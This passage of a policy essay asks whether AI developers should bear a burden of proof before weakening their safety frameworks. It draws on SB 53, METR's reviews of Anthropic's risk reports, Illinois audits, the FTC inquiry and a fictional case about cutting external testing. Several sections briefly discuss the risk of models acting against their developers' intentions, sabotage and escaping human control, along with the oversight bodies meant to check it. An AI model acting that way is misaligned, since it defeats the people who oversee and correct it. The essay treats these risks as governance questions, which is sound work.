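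California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives developers some reason to keep the promises in their frameworks, but a developer that expects to break one can avoid the fine by removing it first and publishing a reason. Without a limit on how far developers can weaken their frameworks, the fine may encourage them to promise less.

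It may also matter which document the law covers. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI has also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It overlaps with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the two can define catastrophic risk differently. If only the compliance documents count as frameworks under SB 53, a company could weaken its better-known policy without being legally required to justify the change.

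Moving a commitment between documents can also make it harder to follow. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, and Zhu found that the account of version 3.0 did not connect the two. The framework's detailed changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

There is no sign so far that the duty to give reasons has made revisions easier to follow. The silent share on the strict measure was 60 per cent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law has had an effect, and some of the later ones came from companies with no earlier revision to compare them with.

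Zhu argues that the law should require developers to list every material change to a framework and its direction, instead of requiring a justification of why it changed. A developer can write a good justification without listing what changed. Under the Covenant, a claimant has to identify a backward step before the state must justify it, and such a list would make backward steps in a framework much easier to identify. Without one, an outsider has to compare two long documents line by line, as Zhu did.

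A redline would meet most of this need with less work, since the developer already has both texts. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while its written explanations failed to mention two of them by the strict measure. But a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted safeguard, so readers still have to work out which edits matter.

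## Should an AI developer have to justify a weaker commitment?

A complete list of changes would show outsiders which commitments a developer had weakened, but it would not require the developer to justify weakening them. A presumption against weakening would require that justification, and a reviewer left in doubt by the developer's reasons would rule against the developer.

Most of the public argument has been about particular revisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin criticized the company for, among other things, abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Among researchers, Zhu proposes only the list of changes, and Stelling and colleagues warn that without changelogs and justifications,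 outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. Better disclosure would meet both concerns without placing a burden of proof on the developer, so the case for a presumption needs further support.

### Relying on a voluntary promise

A rule against going backwards needs a starting point, and a published commitment can provide one if other people have good reason to rely on it. Some of Anthropic's staff apparently did rely on one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. Suppose an engineer accepted a lower salary because Anthropic had promised to pause dangerous training. If the company drops the promise, the engineer loses part of what made the job worth taking.

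The obvious objection is that developers made their commitments voluntarily. States ratified the Covenant, whereas a developer that publishes a framework has signed no treaty. The presumption against weakening commitments would also place the greatest burden on the companies that promised the most, just as the Covenant's rule can require more explanation from a state that has done more.

A company might not be entitled to withdraw a promise once others have acted on it, even if it was free not to make the promise. Portugal's Constitutional Court used its test for legitimate expectations to protect retired civil servants in a similar situation.

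A developer that attracts staff with its promises creates an expectation, and the engineer in the example planned around it. Showing that the expectation was reasonable is harder, because developers openly treat their frameworks as works in progress. The exception for rivals in Anthropic's old policy was one warning that its safeguards might change. People could not reasonably expect the text to stay the same forever, but they could expect the company to have a good reason for weakening it. This supports a duty to justify weakening the policy, but not a ban on doing so.

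The Portuguese principle binds the state, so a legislature would probably have to create a similar duty for developers. The legislature could also deal with the unfairness to generous companies by setting a minimum for all developers, as the European Union's Code of Practice does for its signatories.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has weakened a commitment, because the original text can change without anyone noticing. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a document but kept the same web address or version label, and two of the changes were material. Two people could therefore rely on different documents with the same name. Any rule of this kind would need dated copies that the developer cannot alter.

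### Learning from early mistakes

A developer that weakens a safeguard often puts other people at risk while saving itself time or money. If it halves the time it gives outside testers, for example, it may release a model two weeks sooner. If the testers then miss a flaw that helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have used the model. Similarly, a treasury that cuts a benefit keeps the savings while claimants bear the loss.

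A weaker promise does not always mean more risk, because the original promise may have been a mistake. Developers wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience of the capabilities they were trying to control. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording may be a practical response to this uncertainty, and they suggest that the current frameworks may be better at helping a company learn than at helping outsiders hold it to account.

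A company might discover that it had set a threshold too low, since a model can cross a threshold without being very dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the risk that Anthropic's models could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is not necessarily a fault in the threshold, since an early warning should come before the models are dangerous.

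A strict rule could also protect the wrong safeguard. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 staff hours on a biology quiz that all its new models pass. It wants to use that time instead for laboratory trials, which would show whether the models actually help a novice. A reviewer who looked only at the quiz would see a broken promise, even though the public would be better protected. The reviewer should therefore compare all the protections in place before and after the change, as Warwick recommends when a parliament repeals and replaces a law.

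The need to learn is a good reason to let developers revise their commitments, but a weaker reason to let them do so without proof. A developer that has learned something should have evidence of it, such as the quiz results. Learning from experience also has limits. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices partly by learning from accidents, while some harms from AI could be global or irreversible. A developer therefore cannot safely remove a safeguard to find out whether it was needed.

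How sure the developer should be depends on what is at stake. Suppose that keeping a safeguard costs C a year, and that dropping it would cause expected damage of D a year if the safeguard turns out to be necessary. If q is the probability that it is unnecessary, dropping it makes sense only if (1 − q) × D < C, or q > 1 − C/D. Take a safeguard that costs $10 million a year and may prevent a disaster costing $10 billion:

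- If dropping a necessary safeguard adds a 1 per cent chance of the disaster, D is $100 million, and the developer should be more than 90 per cent sure that it is unnecessary.
- If it adds a 0.2 per cent chance, D is $20 million, and 50 per cent is enough.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but the calculation gives a reason to demand strong proof before a developer weakens protection against a catastrophe, and much less before it drops a promise to update a web page.

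Competition makes the effect on risk harder to judge. Amodei argues that Anthropic can move other companies towards better practices more effectively if it leads the field, so a commitment that made it fall behind could increase the overall risk. But he also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Both effects are plausible, and the burden of proof matters most for disputed questions like their relative size.

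### Evidence that the developer holds

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the state applies to developers too, because they know far more about their models than outsiders do. They have the test results and the records of how staff use unreleased models, and they know what each safeguard costs.

Publishing more pages does not remove this advantage. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes the remark to show that a long report can still be incomplete.

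A developer may have good reasons for leaving things out. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could help the next person who tries it. Information about training methods could let rivals build powerful models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

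Secrecy is a reason to limit publication, but not to put the burden of proof on outsiders, who are even less able to prove anything if they cannot see the evidence. A developer could instead show the evidence to a reviewer in confidence, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026 when METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In the later assessment of AI research, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

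Confidential review works best when experts agree on how to read the evidence, and in this field they often don't. METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. If five experts see the evidence and split three to two, the public learns little from hearing only that the majority was satisfied.

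The lack of settled methods also creates a problem for the presumption against weakening a commitment. If nobody can prove much about the risk, the side with the burden of proof will nearly always lose, and the presumption will become a ban. The reviewer could avoid this by requiring a developer that wants to replace one test with another to prove only that the new test is likely to catch at least as many problems, not that its models are safe. This would not help a developer that removed a test without replacing it, but that developer has a weaker case anyway.

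### METR as a judge

A presumption also needs someone who can reject a bad justification. The UN Committee's version has had limited effect partly because the Committee has little time to apply it.

METR has the most relevant experience. On 20 October 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The section covered the risk that a model would act against its developer's intentions where this could cause great harm. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would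 detect a higher risk.

On this evidence, Anthropic would probably have met a burden of proof that only required it to show that low risk was more likely than not, but not one that required it to rule out the danger with confidence. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had similarly found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

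Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the company's policy, which covers new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a different section for METR, so METR did not decide whether Anthropic was entitled to weaken a commitment. A reviewer with similar expertise could examine whether the company had good reasons for a new threshold, but METR has no power to restore the old one.

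The October review was also fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. The company did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions, so their criticism was genuine.

METR's access has since improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower AI development and promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic to check whether the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to receive almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the company cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. It can still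 redact confidential information, as it did in November.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants.

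METR's repeated criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove a supervisor after an unwelcome report. A law could give evaluators a similar right to stay, and Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators.

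### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. A developer that disliked the findings could not cancel the audits, which gives them an advantage over METR's voluntary reviews.

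An auditor usually checks whether a company has done what it committed to do. If a developer's framework requires outside tests of every model and only eight of its ten models get them, an auditor can report the two failures. But if the developer changes the requirement to "selected models" before the audit, testing eight may be enough. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". The Illinois audits could therefore confirm that a developer was following its framework even after the framework had become much weaker.

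Auditors could avoid this by comparing the current version with the one from the previous audit, then reporting what had changed and whether the developer had recorded its reasons at the time. They would probably need explicit legal authority to judge whether those reasons were good enough. An annual audit may also come too late, because a developer could weaken a safeguard in January and release several models before anyone examined the change.

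As Zhu points out, the EU's AI Office could start making these comparisons sooner, because signatories of the Code of Practice already send it every update. The office could at least identify the weaker commitments and ask about them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over evidence. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry doesn't mean either company broke the law.

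The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A developer that kept advertising outside tests after it had stopped them could face serious legal trouble, but one that openly announced the end of the tests probably would not, because nobody who read the announcement would be misled. The law against deception encourages companies to be honest when they weaken a commitment, but it doesn't stop them from weakening it.

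The law on unfair practices goes a little further, covering substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In 2004 the FTC brought a complaint against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. The FTC alleged that this was unfair, and the company settled.

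That complaint is the closest of these examples to a rule against going backwards, but it protected customers who had already handed over their data because of the promise. A commitment about how a developer will test future models is different because customers can stop using a product after the policy changes, and the people most at risk from a catastrophe may never have been customers. The FTC could decide whether a company had misled or unfairly harmed consumers, but would find it much harder to decide whether a new threshold for biological weapons was safe enough.

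METR has the expertise, Illinois will require audits, and the FTC can demand documents and punish deception. A legislature could combine these in one body. Until one does, a presumption against weakening commitments would mostly serve as a standard for public criticism.

### Trial commitments

A developer that had to justify every weakened commitment might promise less in the first place. The same worry applies to governments, as in the example of the cancelled clinic. Developers could also easily avoid having to justify a change by writing "may consider" instead of "will" in the original commitment.

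Promises also bring benefits that a presumption would not remove. Amodei says that responsible practices attract good staff and sometimes customers, and that other companies then copy the practices. Staff and customers should find a promise less attractive if the company could drop it without giving a reason, so a presumption might even make promises more valuable.

Which effect is larger depends on how likely the developer is to change its mind. Suppose a promise is worth $10 million to a company, and withdrawing it under the presumption would cost $20 million in studies, reviews and delay. If the company sees a 10 per cent chance that it will want to withdraw, the expected cost is $2 million, and the promise is still worthwhile. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected cost is $12 million, and the company would do better to promise nothing. The presumption would therefore discourage promises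 to try something new much more than promises to continue an established practice.

Anthropic made a commitment of this kind "as an experiment" in November 2026. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research to make future AI models more capable. Amodei described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary measures over time.

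Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits would total 84 days. If he is right, the public would lose little from Anthropic abandoning the experiment, but it might lose a good deal if fear of the presumption stopped companies from testing longer waits.

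An earlier trial shows why experiments can be worth protecting. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk from the company's models as practice for obligations it might adopt later. METR and an internal team reviewed it. Four months later, Anthropic's new policy required regular risk reports. The pilot may not have caused that decision, but it let the company try the work before committing to it.

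Genuine trials could reasonably be exempt from the presumption, but the word "experiment" cannot be enough, because developers would then attach it to every promise. A developer that wanted the exemption could state in advance when the trial would end and what it would measure, and then publish the result. The pilot report was a single document, so it ended by itself, but a wait that applies to each new model could continue for years. In the sentence adopting this policy, Anthropic set a length for each wait but no end date for the experiment.

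For the 14-day wait, Anthropic could record each serious problem it finds in a new model and when it finds it. If most problems appear around day 20, the wait is too short. If waiting reveals nothing in five models that would otherwise have been missed, the company has a good reason to stop. Once the trial ended, the company could let the commitment lapse or make it permanent. If it made the commitment permanent, the presumption would apply to any later weakening.

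The exemption should cover only new protections. A developer that suspended its existing outside tests "as an experiment" would be taking away something people already relied on, and should have to justify the suspension beforehand.

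## Rewriting the conditions for a safety commitment: a worked example

Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, has promised in its safety framework to give external testers four weeks' access before every major release. It now wants to promise only that it "will arrange external testing where appropriate". Corvane, a rival that is also fictional, plans to launch a similar model in two weeks, and Larkfield does not want to spend four weeks on tests.

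Suppose a legislature has created a presumption against weaker commitments and appointed a reviewer to apply it. Larkfield gives the reviewer a short file:

- Past tests: outside testers had four weeks with each of the company's last eight major models.
- Problems found: the testers found 40 serious problems that Larkfield's own staff had missed, 22 in the first week, eight in the second, four in the third and six in the fourth. Three of the last six could have helped someone make a biological weapon.
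- Cost of delay: Larkfield expects to lose $15 million for every week it waits, or $60 million in all.
- Options considered: a two-page memo on whether to keep the promise or drop it. Larkfield discussed it with two large customers, who both wanted the model soon.

The late discoveries are realistic. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

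### Is the new promise weaker?

The reviewer starts by matching the new sentence with the one it replaces. Larkfield kept the word "will", so someone who compared only the verbs would find no change. Zhu considered classifying revisions by verb strength alone, but rejected the idea because it would miss most of the material changes developers make. The new promise is plainly weaker, because Larkfield used to promise tests for every major release and now decides case by case, and the new sentence no longer specifies four weeks.

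This step carries over from rights law almost unchanged, since a court does much the same when it compares an old statute with a new one. The reviewer can drop the question of whether the change was "deliberate", because companies don't rewrite their policies by accident and nobody suspects Larkfield of wanting to harm people.

Some changes strengthen one part of a commitment and weaken another. If Larkfield had also promised to publish its testers' reports, the new version would be stronger on disclosure but weaker on testing. Zhu counts a mixed change as a weakening. The same rule suits a presumption against weakening, because Larkfield can still cite the stronger disclosure when it justifies the change.

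### Reasons that concern safety

Larkfield announces that a delay would let a less careful company take the market. Just as a government cannot justify a cut by a deficit target alone, Larkfield cannot rely on the $60 million. It has to explain how the change serves public safety. Its announcement passes this step because the reason it gives is at least about public safety.

The analogy is imperfect because a company may pursue profit and no treaty lists the interests it must weigh. The legislature would therefore have to specify which harms and benefits count. Otherwise Larkfield could cite four extra weeks of medical research with its new model as a benefit, and the reviewer would have no basis for deciding whether to count it.

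### "Inaction would be worse"

Under the Committee's necessity condition, a cut is acceptable if every other policy, or doing nothing, would do more harm. Larkfield's argument has the same form. It claims that if it waits, customers will go to Corvane, which has weaker safeguards, and more people will be harmed.

Developers often argue more modestly that lowering their own safeguards would add little risk once a rival has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors, and OpenAI's clause on rivals relies on this reasoning. Even if true, the claim does not establish necessity. The Committee's condition requires inaction to be worse than the change, and a change that does a little extra harm is still worse than inaction.

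The extra harm may not be small either. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the risk should be between a tenth and a third. A commenter disputed the arithmetic, and how much risk one developer adds does depend on how dangerous the models are. If three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2 per cent, and removing one developer lowers it to 96 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, removing one lowers the total from about 3 to 2 per cent. A developer's argument that it makes little difference is therefore good mainly when disaster is almost certain anyway.

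Courts sometimes reject this kind of argument. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold every operator liable.

Larkfield's stronger argument could succeed in principle. Suppose 10 million people each use one of the two models, and score the expected harm per million users as 1 for Larkfield's model with outside tests, 2 for the same model without them, and 4 for Corvane's. If Larkfield waits, it has 4 million users and Corvane has 6 million, for a total harm of 4 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 28. If Larkfield launches early and takes s million users from Corvane, the total is (4 + s) × 2 + (6 − s) × 4 = 32 − 2s.

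The early launch therefore does less harm only if Larkfield takes more than 2 million of Corvane's 6 million users. If Corvane's model scores 3 instead of 4, Larkfield has to take more than 4 million, and if it scores 2, no number is enough.

Larkfield's estimates concern another company's model, safeguards and customers, whereas many of the estimates in a treasury's deficit forecast concern its own accounts. Williams and colleagues explain that estimates like Larkfield's are hard to check because developers struggle to assess even their own models, rivals may exaggerate what theirs can do, and companies keep some safeguards secret. Corvane has not launched yet, so Larkfield cannot test the product, and the only information about Corvane in Larkfield's file is a launch date.

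Counting users also leaves out some of the harm. A terrorist might not know that Corvane's model is easier to misuse, might find it hard to switch, or might do more damage by using both models together. In each case, weaker safeguards at Larkfield would add to the danger even if Larkfield took millions of users from Corvane.

Corvane can make the same argument. Its managers may believe that their untested model is safer than Larkfield's, while Larkfield's managers believe the opposite. At most one company is right, but both could drop their tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warned that if developers took their competitors' expected systems into account, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. This problem is less likely to arise with a state's necessity argument, because one government's deficit does not usually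 give its neighbour a reason to cut pensions.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show mathematically how such a forecast can be self-fulfilling. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race, and when it is high, they can sustain restraint but not an unconditional race. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable.

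In one of Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too. If the rival would respond with restraint, both firms do better by holding back. The technology and the profits are the same in both cases, so whether "my rival will race anyway" is true depends on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model.

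The model has only two firms and a fixed rate of safety progress, so it cannot predict what Corvane will do, but it shows that a reviewer should not treat a rival's behaviour as fixed. The firms in the model also care only about profit, so a race that is best for them could be much worse for the public.

Larkfield could have tested its forecast by publicly offering to keep its four weeks if Corvane did the same. A refusal from Corvane would have been better evidence than a launch date. On the current record, the reviewer should find that Larkfield has not proved necessity.

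### The options missing from the memo

The memo covers only two options, keeping the promise and dropping it. At least three others would have been worth studying:

- Larkfield could give testers two weeks and much deeper access, which would halve the cost of delay to $30 million.
- It could give them a nearly finished version two weeks earlier, although the final model might differ from the one they tested.
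- It could launch to a small group of vetted customers and complete the four weeks before opening the model to everyone.

Charnock and colleagues support a study of the first option. They think deeper access or more information can partly make up for a short test. For example, testers who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word need fewer attempts to get a reliable result. But they do not think time and access are interchangeable, and testers usually need more time to use deeper access well.

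The duty to study alternatives carries over better than any other condition. The reviewer can check whether Larkfield costed the realistic options before it decided, as Latvia's judges checked what parliament had done about pensions. Larkfield can't raise taxes, but it controls its timetable. If it left the tests until the last month when it could have started earlier, it created part of the emergency, and the reviewer should give that part little weight.

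### An end date when competition has no end

Setting a time limit requires some way to tell when the emergency is over. Portugal's judges could use the EU's deficit procedure for this when they limited prolonged pay cuts in 2014, but nothing comparable shows when competition between AI developers has ended.

Larkfield might promise to restore the four weeks "when competitive pressure eases", but that might never happen. If Corvane launches a model every ten weeks, every Larkfield release will fall within five weeks of a Corvane launch, and Larkfield could describe every release as exceptional.

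A waiver for one release would be a better translation. The old promise would return automatically afterwards, and Larkfield would have to justify any new waiver from the beginning. The legislature could also limit waivers to one a year, because a long series would amount to a permanent change. Williams and colleagues call a similar danger the "boiling frog", in which each small increase in risk looks acceptable and nobody notices the total.

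Even a single waiver may have permanent effects. Larkfield could complete the missing tests after the launch, much as Latvia had to repay its pensioners. Repayment makes up for most of a pensioner's loss, but finding the flaw in week four will not help the victims if someone has already used the model to make a weapon.

### Who bears the risk

Non-discrimination translates least well, because it depends on comparing groups. In 2016 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights warned that childcare cuts and higher childcare fees disproportionately affect women, since women do more of the caring that these services replace. But a biological attack could kill almost anyone. If Larkfield's change exposed the whole population to the same extra danger, it would pass a non-discrimination test however large the danger was.

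Portugal's idea of proportional equality seems more promising because it compares people who make a sacrifice with people who don't, but it works better as a reason to have a presumption than as a condition for rebutting it. Larkfield's shareholders would keep as much as $60 million, while the public would bear most of the risk. Much the same is true whenever a company drops an expensive safeguard, so a condition based on this comparison would rule out good changes along with bad ones.

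The condition is still useful for harms that affect some groups more than others. Suppose seven of the 40 problems involved dangerous medical advice in Bengali or Swahili, languages that Larkfield's own staff do not test. Ending the outside tests would put speakers of those languages at greater risk than English speakers. Larkfield could solve this problem by hiring people to test both languages, but that would not address the risk from biological weapons.

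### Consultation and review

Larkfield can't consult the possible victims of a future attack the way a government can often consult a pensioners' federation about a pension cut, because those victims have no organisation and don't know who they are. It would have to consult substitutes, such as its outside testers, its own safety staff and public health agencies. Its talks with two customers were not enough, since both stood to gain from an early launch. The requirements on timing and records are easy to apply to a safety commitment.

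The outside testers know best what they can find in four weeks, but they also have an interest in keeping their access, so they should give evidence and someone else should decide. The review has to take place before the release because some of the possible harm can't be undone. It also has to be quick, because Larkfield could complete the original tests during a four-week review.

A reviewer with access to both companies could answer questions about Corvane that Larkfield cannot. The reviewer could compare the two models and their safeguards in confidence, then tell Larkfield only whether its claim was correct. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers might inadvertently carry technical knowledge from one to another. The comparison would also require Corvane's cooperation or a legal power to demand it. In this case, nobody has reviewed Larkfield's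 decision, and the file contains too little for a reviewer to check.

### A floor that competitors cannot lower

Under the new wording, Larkfield could release a model that no outsider had tested. A floor like the minimum core for states would prevent this. The minimum core is based on what people need to live, but AI safety has no agreed equivalent, partly because developers measure risk against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines.

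A minimum based on competitors' models can keep falling. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already available. If developers use the full allowance each time, the permitted risk more than doubles after eight rounds (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without anyone breaking the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model could look incrementally safe while the total danger became unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope", particularly for models that anyone can download. The minimum therefore needs a fixed reference point, such as the technology available in 2023, or an absolute limit on risk.

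Either would be difficult to measure, so a minimum amount of testing may be more practical. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides an example. Its signatories must have independent outsiders test for each major type of risk, with two exceptions, neither of which is a rival's launch. A developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if it searched early for qualified testers, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

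The Code also describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most tests, but developers have often allowed much less. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside testers of two Claude models in 2025 had one week.

Larkfield has not signed the Code. If the legislature adopted a similar floor, the "where appropriate" wording would fall below it, and no evidence about Corvane could justify the change. But a testing floor guarantees less than the minimum core does, because food keeps someone alive, while a test only helps show whether a model is dangerous. The floor would also need a rule barring developers from releasing a model until they have fixed the most serious problems.

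### The same case with a replacement

Now suppose Larkfield wants to replace the four weeks with two weeks of much deeper access. Before changing its policy, it gives the eight earlier models to new testers, for two weeks each, without telling them what the previous testers found. The new testers find nine new problems and 38 of the 40 known ones, including all those related to biological weapons.

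The new method has therefore found 47 of the 49 problems now known, compared with 40 for the old one. If the methods were equally good, the new one would lead by at least this much only about 3 per cent of the time. The two problems the new testers missed appeared only in very long conversations, so Larkfield adds a separate test for such conversations. The reviewer repeats part of the trial and gets similar results.

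The change still counts as a weakening at first, because testers get half as long. But Larkfield can now show from its own evidence that keeping the old rule would probably leave more problems undiscovered, without having to predict what Corvane will do. The Code of Practice similarly recognises alternative methods that achieve "equal or superior" safety more efficiently.

The rule no longer needs an end date, because the public has not lost protection that Larkfield must later restore. But future models may be harder to test, so Larkfield lets testers extend the two weeks if they need to. Testers in both trials worked in the same languages, and Larkfield asked them beforehand what access they would need. Deeper access could make it easier for someone to steal the model or its design, so the testers work through an interface that keeps the model on Larkfield's servers. The rule stays above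 the floor, because outsiders still test every major release and the reviewer accepts that two weeks are enough.

A duty to give reasons and a presumption lead to different results:

| Larkfield's change | Duty to give reasons | Presumption against weakening |
|---|---|---|
| "Where appropriate", because of Corvane | Stands once Larkfield publishes its reasons | Falls, so testers still get four weeks |
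| Two weeks with deeper access, no trial | Stands once Larkfield publishes its reasons | Falls, because Larkfield cannot show that it is as good |
| Two weeks with deeper access, successful trial | Stands once Larkfield publishes its reasons | Stands |

If Larkfield only has to give reasons, it gains nothing legally from running the trial. Under the presumption, a successful trial saves it two weeks, or about $30 million, on every comparable release, so it has a good reason to find out whether the replacement works.

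The presumption could also produce the wrong result. Larkfield loses $60 million in the first case because it cannot prove its claims about Corvane, and those claims might be true. If Corvane's model scores 4, waiting does slightly more harm than an early launch that would have taken 3 million of Corvane's users (28 compared with 26), but slightly less than one that would have taken only 1 million (28 compared with 30). The reviewer cannot tell which forecast is right, and that doubt counts against Larkfield under the presumption.
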